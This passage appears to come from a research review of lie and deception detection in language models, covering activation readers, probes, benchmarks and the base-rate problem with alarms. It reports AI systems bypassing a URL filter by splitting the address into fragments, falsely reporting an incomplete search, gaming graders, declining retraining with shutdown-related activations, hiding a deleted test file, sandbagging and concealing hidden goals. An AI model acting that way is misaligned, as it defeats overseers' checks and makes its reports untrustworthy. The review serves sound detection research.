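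This finding is better supported than those from single transcripts. Probes built from pairs of prompts, one mentioning a grader and one not, gave higher scores on the transcripts that the NLA had flagged. Steering against three such probe directions made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also lowered the model's reward, most of all with the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. Awareness of a grader therefore seems to contribute to these mostly stylistic habits. Other features of the tasks contribute too. When Anthropic edited the prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but NLA-measured awareness fell only modestly.

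### Motives read from single transcripts

During most of Mythos 5's later training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA on the most worrying transcripts to look for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. In one audit, the system prompt forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web address. The model wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. In the NLA's descriptions, this was a trick to bypass the filter. Here, too, a reader can tell the purpose from the command without an NLA.

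In another transcript, the NLA descriptions suggested a motive that does not appear in the text. Mythos 5 had to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it stopped after one tool call and reported finding no relevant papers. The descriptions mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although a counter in the prompt showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because it wrongly associated its situation with running out of budget. One could test this by removing the counter, or by steering against the idea of a limited budget, and seeing whether the model kept searching.

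The most alarming descriptions came from a conversation in which the investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining. The model declined calmly and wrote that it would not sabotage anything or deceive its evaluators. The descriptions of those tokens included "resist unjust shutdown" and "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warns against reading these as the model's real position, because the whole conversation was about its autonomy and its objections to retraining. The reply also mentioned sabotage, and the verbalizer could have picked up the word but missed the negation. Comparing these descriptions with those from a reply that declined without mentioning sabotage would help to show whether the word produced them.

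## What limits the detection of a deceptive model

When a description of Mythos 5's activations mentions sabotage, the word may come from a plan to sabotage something or from the model's assurance that it would not. To test how well a tool separates these cases, researchers need statements they know to be lies. Most researchers define a lie as a statement that the model makes but believes is false.

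### Tests on known lies

Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies from models instructed to lie and from models trained to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how some of the labels work. In one setting, the user asks whether a statement is true and the system prompt tells the model to deceive. The reply counts as a lie if it is wrong and the model otherwise judges that statement correctly. In another, the user reveals a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer it knows.

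Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) argue that such results are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex. They therefore built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some invent citations when asked about AI safety, for example, and others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. The organisms mention their secret behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies, so the researchers could check that the models believed what they were denying. For comparison, the researchers used 64 prompts to make ordinary models lie about trivia.

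The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
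| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the transcript including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that were evident in the reasoning.

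The probe trained on simple facts still scored a trained lie higher than an honest reply about three times in four, but its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary instructions, and that threshold was wrong for these models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have the same problem, and would have no known lies to use in setting a better threshold.

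Newer probes do much better on the same kind of organism. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the same text. Their most elaborate probe, which reads many tokens at six layers, reached an AUC of 0.90 or more on five of the eight organisms they tested, seven from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. They also tried a much simpler method, asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This did equally well, with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

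### Readers, probes and transcripts

Reading the transcript alone is a strong way to detect lies about facts that someone can look up. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a 19-team lie-detection contest. Its best detector without access to activations had an average AUC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.945. Detection relied mainly on a small language model that reduced each reply to a list of plain claims and checked them against its own knowledge.

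In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the questions that Gemma could answer. Three language models acting as judges distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted the lies even better, with an AUC of about 0.82. The judges apparently inferred what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. An activation oracle could do the same, so its correct answers about false denials of knowledge need to be checked against the control in which it gets no activation.

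Cooney and colleagues did not test activation readers. The nearest comparison is Denamganaï's test, in which monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from slightly altered copies. For Gemma, other tools did no better than the NLA descriptions. A language model scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens, far below its score when given the conversation itself. The oracle may do better in normal use, because here it answered only the request "Describe this text." and read a layer it was not trained on.

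The transcript's lead also has a mathematical explanation. A model computes its activations from the text, so if the text settles a question, the activations cannot contain more information about it than the text does. A reader can improve on the transcript only when the text does not settle the question, as when a model denies having a hidden aim. Even then, a probe may be more accurate. In Denamganaï's test of whether a hint had caused an answer, the probe found information that the NLA descriptions left out. A reader's advantage is that it can suggest what the lie is about, whereas a probe gives only a score.

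### Did the model believe otherwise?

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One test used requests that made the secret relevant without asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier organism, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time. The new organisms assumed the intended gender 60% of the time for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. If a detector misses a supposed lie by a model with no settled belief, the response may have been wrongly labeled a lie.

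The best method so far is to establish what the model believes before applying any pressure. The MASK benchmark, made by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model will contradict them under pressure. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar with exam questions. They kept only questions the model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards a different answer.

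Many labels made this way are still doubtful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 kinds of situation for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about a quarter changed. In many of the supposed lies, a model had changed its answer after a user disagreed, and some of those changes were probably random.

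Pressure may also change the belief itself. A model playing a company's spokesman might represent the company's story as true while it plays the part. To study this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. Perhaps the probes follow the character's beliefs, or perhaps they had learned something other than truth.

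Even careful work can't remove the problem completely. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must detect the belief somewhere, which is already a form of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, benchmarks can therefore include only lies that show up in at least one setting.

The definition also counts a false statement as a lie even when it would fool nobody. EleutherAI quotes a Liars' Bench example in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. An agent that reports success but omits that it deleted a test file, as Mythos Preview did, is a more realistic worry. Such a report may contain no false statement, and the contest did not measure omissions like this.

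### When a reading mentions deception

An NLA may mention deception because deception is the topic, because the model has noticed that something is wrong, or because the model intends to deceive. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool's result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's late references to deception as a sign that the model had noticed something wrong. The timing supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it, since a model could also form an intention to deceive at the last moment.

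A better test keeps the words the same and changes only whether they are true. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. They removed the written reasoning, so nothing in the transcripts distinguished the lie from the honest denial. Their probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The topic cannot explain this result because it was the same in both. The two organisms might differ in other ways, but the probe was trained mainly on unrelated transcripts, so it had little opportunity to learn those differences.

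The same comparison would work for an NLA. If its descriptions mentioned concealment as often for the honest denial as for the lie, they would reflect the subject of the conversation rather than whether the model was lying. But an auditor of a real model has no matching model known to be honest. A version from before the suspect training could serve as a substitute, though it may differ in many other ways.

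A model's account of its reasoning can be false without being deceptive. Hopkins and colleagues showed models a series of questions in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star on a wrong one. Models that followed the star justified their choice from the content of the question and never mentioned the star. The researchers suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. The same may have happened when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59. In such a case, a reader that found no intention to deceive would be correct.

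### Planted lies and real ones

Cooney and colleagues made their model organisms by putting the secret in a system prompt, collecting the model's responses, and training the model to respond the same way without the prompt. The trained model may still resemble one that is following instructions. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might represent its deception differently, and researchers have no confirmed examples of a highly capable model like this to test.

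Detectors may fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to report their own lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Training on false denials of one ability helped with false denials of another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognize particular situations. EleutherAI found that each of its five linear probes scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset.

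The strongest counterexample comes from models that no researcher trained to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, which the models sometimes answer falsely. Every type of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The test was easier than real monitoring because it used only answers that another model had judged extremely deceptive or fully truthful. It also provides little evidence about whether probes can detect a model that plans its deception over many steps.

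A model trained against a detector may also stop being detectable by it, a possibility that Cooney and colleagues leave for later work.

### When a reading finds nothing

A reader can fail to name something it has received, as happened with the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on secret-word models. At layer 33 of these oracles, the logit lens often ranked the secret word poorly, although a linear probe could still identify it. Removing the effects of the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the correct word's probability than removing them elsewhere.

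The failure to detect a hidden word came from the oracle, not from the model it was reading. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf model gave "moon" a high probability and "leaf" a low one, and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. The failing oracles were often confident in some other word, so checking their confidence might not have revealed the failure.

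These experiments used only five words and one 8B model, but they suggest a problem for detecting deception. If a model has a persistent aim, that aim may be present in many of the activations an oracle trains on, and these oracles failed under that condition. Training the oracle on the original model avoids the problem only if the original did not have the aim. If the model acquired the aim in its earliest training, there may be no version without it.

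Some information may be impossible for a reader to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to state a planted trigger that changes its behaviour, although other methods can detect the trigger. A reader made from that model might have the same limitation. They say this has not been an obstacle in their audits so far, which is only mildly reassuring because an audit doesn't show what it missed. A linear probe doesn't have to put the information into words, but someone has to suspect the property and collect examples of it before training the probe.

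A deceptive model's aim may also be inactive in the text being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they asked about renting computing power, and to deny doing so. It behaved like the original model with customers on the free tier. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials on the business tier, with 2% false alarms, but caught 2% when the model made the same denials on the free tier.

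Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model on the free tier may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe would judge the reply correctly, but an auditor who relied on it would still miss the hidden goal. Similarly, for the organism that did badly at maths on purpose, the AUC for its denials was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. An auditor should therefore read activations while the model is doing a task where the hidden goal would matter, as the agents did when they asked for a recipe. To choose such a task, the auditor needs some idea of what the goal might be.

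### Is the reader honest?

A verbalizer or an oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. If the target has learned to conceal an aim, the copy may have inherited that tendency and could leave out what an auditor wants to know.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, argue that an NLA's training should discourage the verbalizer from leaving out important information, whatever the target would have said in conversation. The reward depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, so such an omission should lower it. They contrast this with asking the target a follow-up question, which works only if the target answers honestly. The argument does not extend to activation oracles, because they are trained to answer particular questions correctly, not to give complete descriptions.

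Most of the available evidence suggests that a reader made from a deceptive model can still reveal what that model conceals. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim had learned to conceal its interest in reward-model biases, but the verbalizer made from it still named them. Oracles made from censored Qwen models also revealed facts that the original models withheld. But both targets had learned to withhold things from users in conversation, and this habit may not have carried over to the different task of describing activations. A broader tendency to conceal might survive the training that turns a model into a reader.

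The reward is also a weak guarantee that an NLA will reveal deception. It penalises an omission only in proportion to how much the missing item would have helped the reconstruction, and Sood's experiments suggest that a true statement about what influenced an answer may not help at all. The reward therefore trains an NLA to convey whatever takes up much of the activation, which may not include a small but important intention. Denamganaï's proof shows that the verbalizer and the reconstructor can also come to use words in a way that misleads a person.

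One precaution is to use a second reader made from a related model without the suspect training. Li and colleagues found that an earlier relative of Llama-3.1-8B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as the model itself did. If the two readers disagree about a possible aim, the disagreement is worth investigating, though it may come from differences in what they know rather than from dishonesty.

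### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 60% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 60 of them. It also flags 4% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 3,996. The probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{60}{60 + 3{,}996} \approx 1.5\%$$

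About 66 of every 67 alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06% without any loss of detection. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 0.06%, one would have to run the detector on about 5,000 honest transcripts without a single false alarm.

Even a detector with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues report flagging 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials in their two model organisms. At those rates, if one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of the flagged denials would be lies.

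Raising a probe's threshold can lower the share of its alarms that are correct. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. If those false-alarm rates applied to whole transcripts, and one in 1,000 were deceptive, the stricter threshold would reduce the share of correct alarms from 2.8% to 1.9%, because it would remove two-thirds of the correct alarms but only half of the false ones. The true shares would probably be lower, because a transcript with many turns has more chances to set off a false alarm.

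Alarms are more reliable when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one transcript in ten is deceptive, a detector that flags 60% of deceptive transcripts and 4% of honest ones is right in 62.5% of its alarms. Requiring a second detector with the same rates to agree would raise the original 1.5% to about 18% if the two detectors' errors were independent, but the pair would catch only 36% of the deceptive transcripts. Two readings of the same activation do not have independent errors, since the same misleading word may affect both.

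A negative result from the detector is also weak evidence. It lowers the chance that a transcript is deceptive only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,400.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The strong hope is that it could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope far beyond current methods. Activation readers have no better record on known lies.

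A reading can still serve as a lead if checking it takes little work. An alarm rate of 4% would send about 4,000 of the 100,000 transcripts for review. Another model could review that many, but a small team of people could not. The reviewer should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reading, such as a deleted file, a tool result that contradicts the report, or a change in behaviour when the suspected motive is removed from the prompt. If the review finds nothing, the reading alone doesn't establish that the model was deceptive.
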